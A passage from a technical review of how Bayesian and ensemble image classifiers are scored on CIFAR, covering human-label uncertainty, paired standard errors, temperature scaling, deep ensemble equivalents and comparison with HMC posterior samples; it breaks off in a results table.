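A single label cannot show that an image is ambiguous, so Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked 2,571 people to classify 200 CIFAR-10 test images each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. If $h_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$ for an image, the log-loss of a prediction $p$, averaged over their answers, is $-\sum_k h_k \ln p_k$. This equals the entropy of their answers plus the divergence between $h$ and $p$.

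*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) reports that the human labels have an average entropy of 0.17, so no network can achieve a lower average log-loss on those labels. Many images have an entropy of zero because everyone agreed on the label. Among the rest, *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) reports a median of 0.1705, about the entropy that results when two people in fifty choose the same different class.

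Peterson and colleagues scored networks against both the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and the human ones. Each cell below gives the two log-losses in that order.

| Network | Ordinary training | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 labels | Fine-tuned on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.26 / 0.71 | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.34 |
| PreResNet | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.65 | 0.21 / 0.35 |
| DenseNet | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.59 | 0.17 / 0.32 |
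| PyramidNet | 0.12 / 0.54 | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.13 / 0.28 |

After ordinary training, PreResNet had a lower log-loss than VGG on the CIFAR-10 labels but a higher one on the human labels. Fine-tuning on human labels greatly reduced every network's log-loss on those labels. Compared with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 labels, it raised log-loss on the CIFAR-10 labels by 0.01 to 0.03. A method that represents human disagreement better can therefore score slightly worse on the CIFAR-10 labels.

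Ordinary log-loss can fall below the human entropy of 0.17. PyramidNet scored 0.12 on the CIFAR-10 labels, which would be very unlikely if each label were one randomly chosen participant's answer. The official labels behave more like majority votes, which remove most of the disagreement.

The choice of labels also affects calibration. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fitted a temperature to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H and got 2.03 with majority labels but 3.18 with the full human distributions. Networks calibrated to majority labels therefore remain overconfident about the label a random person would give. In a simulated three-class problem, temperature scaling lowered ECE on majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised it on individual annotators' labels from 0.063 to 0.096. Tao and colleagues also found that one randomly chosen annotation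 per image worked as well as the full distribution, so the problem comes from taking a majority vote, not from collecting only one label per image.

In *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) trained several output layers on the same frozen CIFAR-10 features and found a sharp conflict between ECE and agreement with people. A layer that computes probabilities with a formula from quantum mechanics had an ECE of 0.0819, against 0.0355 for an ordinary softmax layer, but its divergence from the human labels, 0.336, was the lowest of all the methods compared. One possible reason is that the layer spreads its probability more widely, which would count as underconfidence on the official labels. In the same experiment, temperature scaling raised ECE to 0.0510, the opposite of its usual effect,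 so the exact values deserve some caution.

The human labels in CIFAR-10H are imperfect too. Participants had to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, so some of their disagreement probably comes from careless mistakes. With about 51 answers per image, everyone can agree by chance even if a few percent of people would choose another class. A good score on CIFAR-10H is useful evidence that a network's probabilities resemble these participants' answers, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are correct.

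### Standard errors and paired comparisons

Log-loss is an average over images, so if the losses on $n$ test images have standard deviation $\sigma$, its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For example, if a CIFAR-10 network has a loss of 0.02 on 95% of the 10,000 test images and 2.5 on the other 5%, its log-loss is 0.144, the standard deviation is 0.54 and the standard error is 0.0054. Another 10,000 images of the same kind could easily give a log-loss of 0.135 or 0.153.

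Two methods scored on the same test set share much of this error. They tend to struggle with the same blurry animals and wrong labels, and a test set with more of these raises both log-losses. A paired comparison removes the shared part. It takes the difference between the two losses on each image and computes the standard error of the average difference. If both methods have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between their losses is $\rho$, this is

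$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

| Correlation between losses | Standard error of the difference | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as if the test sets were separate) | 0.0076 | 0.0153 |
| 0.9 | 0.0024 | 0.0048 |
| 0.99 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |

In Maddox and colleagues' results for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, SWA's log-loss was 0.0047 lower than SWAG's. If the standard deviation were the same as in the example, this difference would be about two standard errors at a correlation of 0.9 and about six at 0.99. Readers cannot calculate the correlation from the published averages, but they could if authors also published the loss on every test image.

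*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which uses log-loss on CIFAR-10H as its main score, trains each method with the same five random seeds and compares the results, paired by seed, with a Wilcoxon test. Pairing removes variation that the methods share because of the seed, but it does not measure how much the result depends on the test images. With five pairs, the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/32, or about 0.03.

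### When methods differ by thousandths

A difference of 0.001 in log-loss adds up to 10 over the 10,000 test images, which is less than the loss from a single image whose true class is given a probability of 0.000001. In the example above, even if the losses of the two methods had a correlation of 0.9, the test set would need about 230,000 images for a difference of 0.001 to equal two standard errors.

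Wrong labels can produce larger differences. If one method gives the recorded labels of the 54 doubtful CIFAR-10 images twice as much probability as another, its log-loss is lower by 0.0037. On the 585 doubtful CIFAR-100 images, the same doubling lowers log-loss by 0.041. A method could achieve this simply by being less certain on every image, although that would raise its log-loss somewhat on the correctly labelled ones. A simple check is to repeat the comparison without the doubtful images, which Northcutt and colleagues have published. If the order of the methods changes, the original difference is weak evidence about which one is better.

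Larger differences in log-loss are much less likely to come from label noise or sampling error. In Suteu and Şerban's CIFAR-10 results, a single ResNet-18 and a deep ensemble of four differed by 0.082. That is about 20 times the change from doubling the probability a model assigns to each of the 54 doubtful labels, and it is probably many standard errors even without pairing.

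## The view that methods should be compared only after temperature scaling

Overconfidence can often explain a difference of 0.08 in log-loss, which is too large to come from label noise or sampling error. If one network is overconfident and another is not, fitting a single temperature takes very little effort and may remove most of the difference. Ashukha and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare log-losses only after giving every method its best temperature.

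### Why raw log-loss can rank methods by accident

Doubling all of a network's logits leaves its predicted class for every image unchanged but changes its log-loss, which gets much worse if the network was already overconfident. The best temperature for the doubled logits is exactly twice the original's, so after temperature scaling the two versions give identical probabilities. The difference in their raw log-loss therefore comes only from the scale of their logits.

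Ordinary training does not set this scale to suit new images. Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, holding out 10% of the training images. They compared rules for when to stop training, and temperature-scaled every final network. Stopping where held-out log-loss was lowest after temperature scaling usually gave a better final network than stopping where raw held-out log-loss was lowest. So choosing by raw log-loss tends to select a worse network even when the candidates are successive versions of the same one.

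Ashukha and colleagues found that temperature scaling reversed a log-loss comparison on ImageNet. They used test-time augmentation, giving each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the image. With 50 networks, this lowered the error from 20.63% to 19.39% but made log-loss worse before temperature scaling, because the heavy cropping worsened the ensemble's calibration. At the best temperature, augmentation improved log-loss from 0.788 to 0.739.

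### Calibrated log-likelihood and test-time cross-validation

The calibrated log-likelihood is the test log-likelihood at the temperature that is best on held-out data. Its negative, the calibrated log-loss, is easier to compare with the values given so far. For an ensemble, the temperature has to be chosen for the averaged prediction, because Fredsgaard and Schmidt, among others, found that tuning each member separately works less well.

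CIFAR has no validation set, so Ashukha and colleagues take the held-out data from the test set without scoring any image at a temperature fitted to it. They call the procedure test-time cross-validation. It splits the 10,000 test images at random into halves $A$ and $B$. If $L_A(T)$ is the log-loss on half $A$ at temperature $T$, and $T_A$ is the temperature that minimises it, the score for one split is

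$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl[L_B(T_A) + L_A(T_B)\bigr].$$

They average this over five random splits and score all 10,000 images in each, so the result is less noisy than one from the usual practice of tuning on one half and scoring the other. The repetition removes only the variation due to the split, not the error from using these particular test images.

Fitting the temperature on only 5,000 images raises the expected log-loss on new images very little. By a standard large-sample approximation, fitting $k$ parameters on $n$ images raises it by about $k/2n$, which is 0.0001 for one temperature and 5,000 images. For the 10,100 parameters of matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, the increase would be about 1. The approximation is unreliable at that size, but it shows why matrix scaling needs regularization.

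*Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (2026), a study of how log-loss changes along paths between trained Bayesian networks, still uses the simpler split. It fits temperatures on 2,000 test images and evaluates on the other 8,000. The conclusion of its main comparison also holds without temperature scaling.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

A calibrated log-loss of 0.614 means little to someone who doesn't know what else is achievable with the same architecture. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert it into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method that averages $k$ samples is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

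$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k)\,\},$$

where CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood and linear interpolation fills in the values between whole numbers of networks. The conversion needs large deep ensembles for reference. Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on each dataset, 1,024 in all. The architectures were VGG-16, PreResNet-110, PreResNet-164 and WideResNet-28x10.

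The methods they tested include snapshot ensembles and fast geometric ensembles. Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the learning rate in cycles, as cyclical SGLD does, but add no noise and save one network per cycle. Fast geometric ensembles start from a trained network and collect others near it, using cycles of only two or four epochs. The table gives the test error and calibrated log-loss on CIFAR-10 with ten samples per method.

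| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.83% / 0.223 | 4.52% / 0.144 | 3.70% / 0.125 |
| Dropout | 5.82% / 0.224 | – | 3.63% / 0.119 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 5.82% / 0.201 | 4.65% / 0.146 | 3.88% / 0.122 |
| Variational inference | 5.50% / 0.184 | 4.66% / 0.146 | 3.94% / 0.127 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 5.69% / 0.178 | 4.36% / 0.130 | 3.77% / 0.113 |
| SWAG | 5.49% / 0.171 | 4.21% / 0.128 | 3.34% / 0.105 |
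| Cyclical SGLD | 5.71% / 0.176 | 4.30% / 0.131 | 3.63% / 0.114 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 5.00% / 0.160 | 3.89% / 0.124 | 3.33% / 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.57% / 0.148 | 3.50% / 0.107 | 3.01% / 0.095 |

With more samples the methods separate further. The next table gives the deep ensemble equivalent of 100 samples.

| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
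|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Ashukha and colleagues sort the methods into three groups below deep ensembles. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD visit several solutions and keep improving as they collect samples. SWAG and fast geometric ensembles collect points around one solution and level off when they perform about as well as a deep ensemble of a few networks. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference sample around a single trained network, and a hundred of their samples perform about as well as a deep ensemble of one to three networks. The grouping is clearer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10,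 where cyclical SGLD on the WideResNet was equivalent to only 4.1 networks, barely ahead of SWAG.

The value of 100 for snapshot ensembles looks too good. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the reference networks for that combination needed longer training or a different learning rate. Poorly trained reference networks make every other method look better, which is a weakness of the measure.

The measure also leaves out training time. Cyclical SGLD saves three samples per 50-epoch cycle, so 100 samples take about 1,700 epochs, as many as five or six ordinary WideResNets. On CIFAR-100, these samples match a deep ensemble of 19 networks, which would take longer to train, but every prediction requires 100 passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, they match an ensemble of only four, which would have taken fewer epochs to train. Across the CIFAR experiments, methods that save several networks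 from one run typically needed two to five times fewer epochs than deep ensembles of the same quality, but up to 25 times more computation at test time.

### How much of the Bayesian advantage remains

When each method uses its best temperature, a single network roughly matches dropout, K-FAC Laplace and variational inference on CIFAR-10 with every architecture except VGG-16. On PreResNet-164 it is ahead of K-FAC Laplace and variational inference, but by less than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling also moves deep ensembles into first place for VGG-16 and WideResNet.

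SWAG keeps a real advantage over a single SGD network, but temperature scaling can provide much of the same benefit. In the original SWAG experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature-scaling SWA, the single network at the centre of SWAG's Gaussian, cut SWAG's lead over it in log-loss from 0.061 to 0.006 for WideResNet and from 0.078 to 0.018 for PreResNet-164. Maddox and colleagues did not temperature-scale SWAG itself, so these comparisons are somewhat unfair to it. Even so, most of the improvement in log-loss from sampling the Gaussian on CIFAR-100 came from correcting overconfidence, which fitting a single temperature could also do.

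Test-time augmentation narrows the gap further. With ten random crops and flips per image, the calibrated log-loss of a single VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.223 to 0.174. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference with the same augmentation scored 0.177, 0.171 and 0.169. The single augmented network therefore achieved most of their improvement over an unaugmented network without a distribution over weights.

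### Does the score measure more than accuracy?

Across Ashukha and colleagues' models, the correlation between accuracy and log-likelihood rises from above 0.86 before temperature scaling to above 0.95 at the best temperature. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit on accuracy accounts for at least 74% of the variation in raw log-likelihood and at least 90% of the variation in calibrated log-likelihood. A sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone who already knows the accuracy should compute the calibrated score.

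The correlations cover models whose accuracies differ widely, so any score that improves with accuracy looks redundant. Calibrated log-loss is more informative among methods with similar error rates. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, dropout and K-FAC Laplace both have an error of 5.82%, but their calibrated log-losses are 0.224 and 0.201. With WideResNet, the fast geometric ensemble makes slightly more errors than the single network but has a lower log-loss, 0.113 compared with 0.125.

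Such differences can come from refinement. In the earlier example of two calibrated members, averaging and rescaling left accuracy at 80% but lowered log-loss from 0.500 to 0.374, because the average separated easy images from hard ones. In their early-stopping study, Berta and colleagues call refinement a more comprehensive measure than accuracy because it depends on the whole distribution of predictions.

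The calibrated log-likelihood therefore adds little information beyond accuracy for choosing between a deep ensemble and dropout. It is useful for comparing methods whose accuracies differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, as is common in papers on Bayesian methods.

### Three objections

Temperature scaling needs labelled images that the network has not trained on. Test-time cross-validation supplies them on a benchmark, but someone who deploys a classifier has no labelled test set and must give up training images or collect new ones. A modest number is enough, because by the approximation above, a temperature fitted on 500 images gives a negative log-likelihood only about 0.001 higher than the best temperature would. Very small sets are risky, and Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard, so that scaling can never make a network more confident.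 This would suit overconfident single networks, but it would prevent the correction of many ensembles, which averaging has left underconfident.

The second objection is that a temperature fitted on CIFAR may be wrong for other images. Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10 fail on STL-10, although it contains mostly the same classes. Temperature scaling did better on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images. David fitted temperatures on clean images and applied them unchanged to 19 kinds of corruption, which lowered the average log-loss of single networks from 2.776 to 2.390 and ECE from 0.234 to 0.118. David's own Bayesian method, the tubular Laplace approximation, had the same ECE and a higher log-loss of 2.464. An ECE of 0.118 is still four times the value on clean images, so the temperatures were far from ideal, but the Bayesian method did not transfer better in this test.

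The third objection is that temperature scaling defeats the purpose of the comparison. A Bayesian method is supposed to produce sensible probabilities without later correction, because it averages over what the training data leave uncertain. Giving every method its best temperature removes the failure that this averaging should prevent, so a method that was calibrated from the start gets no credit over one that was overconfident.

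Many Bayesian methods on CIFAR also need such tuning, which weakens this objection. Ashukha and colleagues used held-out images to choose the width of the K-FAC Laplace distribution, and the best setting on CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.022 for WideResNet to 0.478 for PreResNet-110. For variational inference, they multiplied the term that keeps the distribution close to the prior by 0.0001 or less, instead of the theoretical value of 1. The temperature, which sets the power to which a method raises the posterior, is another such setting. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its effect varies substantially between approximate inference methods.

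David's experiments include two Laplace approximations that were not tuned on held-out data. Both cover only the last layer of the network and use only the training data to set the width of the prior.

| Method, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 72.4% | 1.356 | 0.262 |
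| Last-layer Laplace, linearized | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 |

The linearized version replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. It must have been underconfident on many images, because a network that is right 73.9% of the time and overconfident everywhere can have an ECE of at most 0.261. When David chose the prior on held-out data instead, both approximations became so narrow that they were nearly identical to the single network.

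The objection is sound in principle, but it applies to few of the methods in use. It is strongest for a method that fixes all its settings without held-out labels. For such a method, the raw log-loss is worth reporting alongside the calibrated one, because the difference between them estimates how much a single temperature would have helped.

### One temperature or a richer correction

If a single temperature removed all miscalibration, the calibrated log-loss would measure refinement exactly. Berta and colleagues prove in the early-stopping study that this happens in a simple case, where a linear classifier is applied to two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed with opposite means and the same covariance. The classifier's logits can then be miscalibrated only in scale, so dividing them by the right temperature makes the calibration error zero.

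Small changes to the assumptions break this result. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, let the two classes have different covariances. If $z$ is the classifier's logit, the correct probability of the positive class is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az^2 + bz + c)}}.$$

Temperature scaling can adjust only $b$. With more classes, the correct formula has far more parameters, and held-out data are scarce. The proposed method applies temperature scaling first, then fits a full matrix with a penalty on entries that depart from the temperature-scaling solution. The penalty weakens as the number of held-out images grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when there are few images.

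Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, measured how much miscalibration remains on CIFAR after scaling with a single temperature. They fitted 13 recalibration methods to ResNet-50 networks on 5,000 held-out images and averaged the results over ten seeds. Their own method passes all of an image's logits through one increasing curve, so the predicted class never changes. The curve's shape depends on the two largest probabilities for that image.

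| Correction | CIFAR-10: log-loss / ECE | CIFAR-100: log-loss / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 / 0.0313 | 0.976 / 0.1177 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.166 / 0.0096 | 0.876 / 0.0444 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.158 / 0.0091 | 0.825 / 0.0381 |
| Histogram binning | 0.350 / 0.0086 | 2.179 / 0.0653 |
| Zhan and Shen's method | 0.155 / 0.0060 | 0.778 / 0.0189 |

Temperature scaling achieved 80% of the best method's improvement in log-loss on CIFAR-10, but only half of it on CIFAR-100. One reason is that a single temperature cannot correct different amounts of overconfidence on images with similar largest logits. Among CIFAR-100 images whose largest logit was between 10 and 11, the uncorrected networks were overconfident by 18 percentage points when the second-largest logit was close to the largest, and by only 4 points otherwise.

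Matrix scaling also beat temperature scaling here, although it had failed badly on CIFAR-100 in the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues. Vasilev and D'yakonov found that matrix scaling reduced accuracy on every dataset they tried except CIFAR-10. All three studies held out the same number of images, so the difference is probably due to how the matrix was fitted.

Histogram binning slightly beat temperature scaling on ECE for CIFAR-10 but had more than twice the log-loss. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by judging recalibration methods on the improvement in a proper score, which also counts any damage to the classifier's ability to separate the classes. The benchmark contains nearly 2,000 experiments, mostly on tabular data, and its image datasets include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Smooth corrections did better than binning, and problems with many classes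 needed methods designed for them.

These results weaken the claim that scaling with a single temperature makes all methods comparable. On CIFAR-100, replacing temperature scaling with Zhan and Shen's method lowered log-loss by a further 0.098, more than many published differences between Bayesian methods. A ranking by calibrated log-likelihood could therefore still partly reflect miscalibration that temperature scaling cannot correct. A more flexible correction would remove more of it, but researchers would have to agree on which one to use, whereas a single temperature is easy to reproduce and hard to overfit.

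### Whether new methods face a scaled baseline

In David's comparison, temperature scaling alone achieved about 90% of the tubular method's improvement in log-loss over a single network on CIFAR-100, with one forward pass per image instead of 25. On ImageNet, temperature scaling beat the tubular method on both log-loss and ECE. Without the scaled network as a baseline, the tubular method would have looked far more valuable.

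Other recent tables probably lack a row for a temperature-scaled single network. The single ResNet-18 networks in the 2026 papers by Zamyatin and colleagues and by Suteu and Şerban have ECEs of 0.034 and 0.035 on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.031 of Zhan and Shen's uncorrected networks, and log-losses of 0.237 and 0.238. If temperature scaling lowered these log-losses by a fifth, as it did for Zhan and Shen, they would fall to about 0.19. That would be lower than the unscaled log-losses of dropout (0.210) and BatchEnsemble (0.230) and close to that of Suteu and Şerban's normalization ensemble (0.185). The deep ensembles, at 0.152 and 0.156, would still be clearly better. This estimate is rough, and scaling would improve the other methods too, but fitting one temperature per method would show how they compare without training any new networks.

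## The view that neither score tells how close a method is to the exact posterior

Temperature scaling makes it easier to compare how well methods predict, but researchers may also want to know how closely a Bayesian method approximates the posterior. ECE and negative log-likelihood compare predictions with labels, and neither formula includes the posterior. A method can therefore score well but approximate the posterior poorly, or the reverse. Proponents of this view argue that the way to test an approximation is to compare it with the exact posterior, or with a very careful sample from it.

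Papers on samplers often don't check how close their samples are to the exact posterior. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, ran a sampler on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and averaged the sampled networks. The average had a log-loss of 0.194, against 0.243 for a network trained with SGD and batch normalization, although it was slightly less accurate (93.9% against 94.4%). They concluded that sampling the posterior of large image classifiers is possible. But their sampler corrects for minibatch noise by assuming that this noise is equally strong everywhere in weight space. They did not expect the assumption to hold and acknowledged that the samples would be biased, and we cannot tell from the log-loss how large that bias is.

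In 2025, Paulin and colleagues proved bounds on the bias of their sampler. The proofs assume that the posterior has a single smooth peak, which is not true of deep networks. In their experiments on image classifiers, they relied on predictive scores.

### Three distances

The argument turns on three distances that are easy to confuse.

| Distance | What it compares | What one needs to measure it |
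|---|---|---|
| Prediction to truth | The method's class probabilities and the true ones | Labelled test images |
| Prediction to exact prediction | The method's class probabilities and the exact predictive distribution | The exact predictive distribution on the test images |
| Approximate to exact posterior | Two distributions over weights | The exact posterior |

Expected log-loss depends only on label uncertainty, which is the same for every method, and on how far the method's probabilities are from the true ones. It does not depend on how close they are to the exact predictive distribution. Suppose that nine out of ten images of a certain kind show cats, but the exact predictive distribution gives "cat" a probability of only 0.7, because the prior was unsuitable or there was too little training data. A perfect approximation also gives 0.7, and its expected log-loss on these images is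 0.441. A poor approximation that happens to give 0.9 has an expected log-loss of 0.325, so it scores better because its prediction is more accurate, even though it is further from the exact predictive distribution.

Similar predictions do not guarantee similar weights either. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions.

### A regression in which the best score picks the worst posterior

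Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, show how much the distances can differ in models with two parameters, where the exact posterior is easy to compute. They drew 500 points from the curve $y = -2x - 1 + x^2$ with added noise and fitted a straight line to them. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the data correctly, because the data follow a curve.

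They then approximated the posterior with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of SGD, using five learning rates from 0.001 to 10, and computed each version's log-likelihood on 10,000 new test points. Every version was wider than the exact posterior. The learning rate of 10 gave the best test log-likelihood and the worst approximation. Under the exact posterior, the slope of the line lies between −1.96 and −1.79 with 95% probability, so a researcher would conclude that $y$ tends to fall as $x$ rises. Under the SWAG version with the best test log-likelihood, the interval runs from −4.46 to 0.74, about 30 times as wide. It includes zero, so a researcher who chose the learning rate by test log-likelihood could not be sure whether $y$ rises or falls with $x$.

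A short calculation explains the result. If a normal forecast has variance $\tau^2$ and its squared errors average $v$, its expected log-loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\tau^2) + \frac{v}{2\tau^2},$$

which is smallest at $\tau^2 = v$. The noise in this example has variance 0.5, and the missing $x^2$ term adds another 2.0, so the squared errors around the best line average about 2.5. The model allows only 0.5 for noise. Log-loss therefore improves if uncertainty about the line supplies roughly the other 2.0. The exact posterior supplies only a few thousandths, since 500 points determine a line very precisely. The slope interval at a learning rate of 10 corresponds to a variance of about 1.8, which is about the right size to cover the missing curve. The extra spread makes up for a fault in the model and has nothing to do with what the data leave uncertain about the slope.

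The same thing can happen on CIFAR. Any extra spread over weights lowers the confidence of an overconfident network and improves its log-loss, whether or not the posterior contains that spread. Maddox and colleagues tuned SWAG on held-out images, as most researchers tune their methods. This is a reasonable way to get good predictions, but in the regression it selects the worst available approximation to the posterior.

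### The counterexample with a correct model

The problem is worse when the model is misspecified, but it also occurs when the model is correct. In another example, Deshpande and colleagues drew ten points from a straight line and fitted a model with the right form and noise level. They compared the exact posterior with a Gaussian approximation whose variances they scaled up in steps. Moderately widened approximations had a better test log-likelihood than the exact posterior, by more than the sampling error. The score got worse only when they widened the approximation further.

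This happens because, with ten data points, the posterior is centred some way from the true parameters. A wider distribution puts more probability near those parameters, which helps it predict new data from that line.

This counterexample is weaker than the one with SWAG. A standard result is that, averaged over parameters drawn from the prior and data drawn from the model, no forecast has a lower log-loss than the exact predictive distribution. An approximation can do better only in particular cases. Deshpande and colleagues fixed the true intercept and slope at −1 and −2, but used a prior under which the two are likely to be nearly equal. Only about one draw in 40 from this prior is as unusual. The counterexample still holds, because a researcher has one dataset and cannot average over others.

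With a correct model and enough data, the exact predictive distribution converges to the true distribution, so log-loss measures how close a method is to both. Deshpande and colleagues reply that practically every real model is misspecified, and that someone with enough data to be certain of the parameters has little reason to approximate a posterior.

They still regard log-likelihood as a strong choice when the goal is accurate prediction. It estimates closeness to the true distribution even when the model is wrong, whereas many arguments for acting on the exact posterior assume a correct model. It is also essentially the only strictly proper score that depends only on the probability given to the observed outcome. But even for prediction, log-likelihood measures only one kind of closeness. In an example with 100,000 training points, the model with the better log-likelihood made slightly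 larger errors in its point forecasts (a root-mean-square error of 1.025 against 1.000). They advise stating the goal before choosing the measure.

On CIFAR, nobody is interested in the value of an individual weight, so a wrong interval for a parameter does little harm in itself. A method's distance from the exact predictive distribution matters more. For example, some applications use disagreement between sampled networks to choose which images a person should label next, which makes sense only if the disagreement reflects what the training data leave uncertain.

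### Sampling the posterior of a CIFAR network

Measuring how close a method is to the exact posterior requires a reference for comparison. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced one in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior. For weights $w$ and momentum $m$, the total energy is

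$$H(w, m) = -\ln p(w \mid D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2.$$

To generate each new sample, the computer draws a random momentum, follows the particle for a fixed time in many small steps, and accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. Perfect motion would conserve the energy $H$, so rejections come only from the errors of the small steps. SGLD leaves out this test. HMC also computes every gradient on the whole training set, which removes the minibatch noise.

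Izmailov and colleagues ran each trajectory for a time of $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prior. On a normal distribution of that width, the particle would have a period of $2\pi\sigma$. A quarter of a period exchanges position and momentum, so the new position would be independent of the old one. The steps had to be tiny to keep the acceptance probability high. In one test, it averaged 72% at a step size of 0.00001 and 12.5% at 0.0005. One sample on CIFAR-10 therefore took about 70,000 steps, each of them a full pass through the training images.

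They ran three chains from different random starts and, from each, discarded the first 50 samples and kept the next 240. Including the discarded samples, the CIFAR-10 run took over 60 million passes through the data, about as many as 200,000 ordinary training runs of 300 epochs each would take. The computation ran on 512 specialised processors.

The network was a ResNet-20 with two changes. Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, which makes the likelihood unclear, so the researchers replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also used a smooth activation function, which raised the acceptance rate. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, which divides evenly among the 512 processors. They did not use data augmentation, because a randomly changing training set has no clear likelihood. Augmentation, the random cropping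 and flipping of training images, is standard on CIFAR.

With these choices, the reference is the posterior of a smaller network trained on less data. Averaging all three chains gives 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks discussed earlier reach about 95%. It is still unknown how far SWAG or dropout is from the posterior of a WideResNet trained with augmentation.

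### Agreement and total variation

Izmailov and colleagues compared cheaper methods with HMC by two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which both predict the same class. Total variation compares the full lists of probabilities:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl|\hat p(k \mid x_i) - p(k \mid x_i)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the method's prediction and $p$ is HMC's. If HMC gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, and an ensemble gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, the total variation on that image is 0.1 and the two still agree. The average confidences of two methods can never differ by more than their total variation. Neither measure uses the labels.

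The table gives the CIFAR-10 results from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* The top row compares one HMC chain with the average of the other two to show how closely the chains agree.

| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
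| Single SGD network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Variational inference and the deep ensemble had the best calibration on the CIFAR-10 test images, but variational inference was further from HMC than every other method except the single network. Ranking the approximations by calibration would therefore wrongly place variational inference near the top. Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as a non-Bayesian competitor, were closer to the posterior than this explicitly Bayesian method.

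One passage in the study ranks deep ensembles ahead of SGLD on total variation, but its table ranks SGLD ahead. The difference is only 0.005, and a later experiment suggests that it depends on how the ensemble is trained. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, trained ensembles of 50 networks with the same architecture and compared them with the published HMC samples. Their ordinary deep ensemble had a total variation of 0.100, lower than the 0.110 reported for SGLD.

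### The reference is itself badly calibrated

Balabanov and colleagues also computed the usual scores for HMC. Their table includes ensembles of weight-averaged networks, and dropout ensembles, in which each of the 50 networks makes a single prediction with dropout switched on.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| HMC | 90.7% | 0.307 | 0.059 | 0 |
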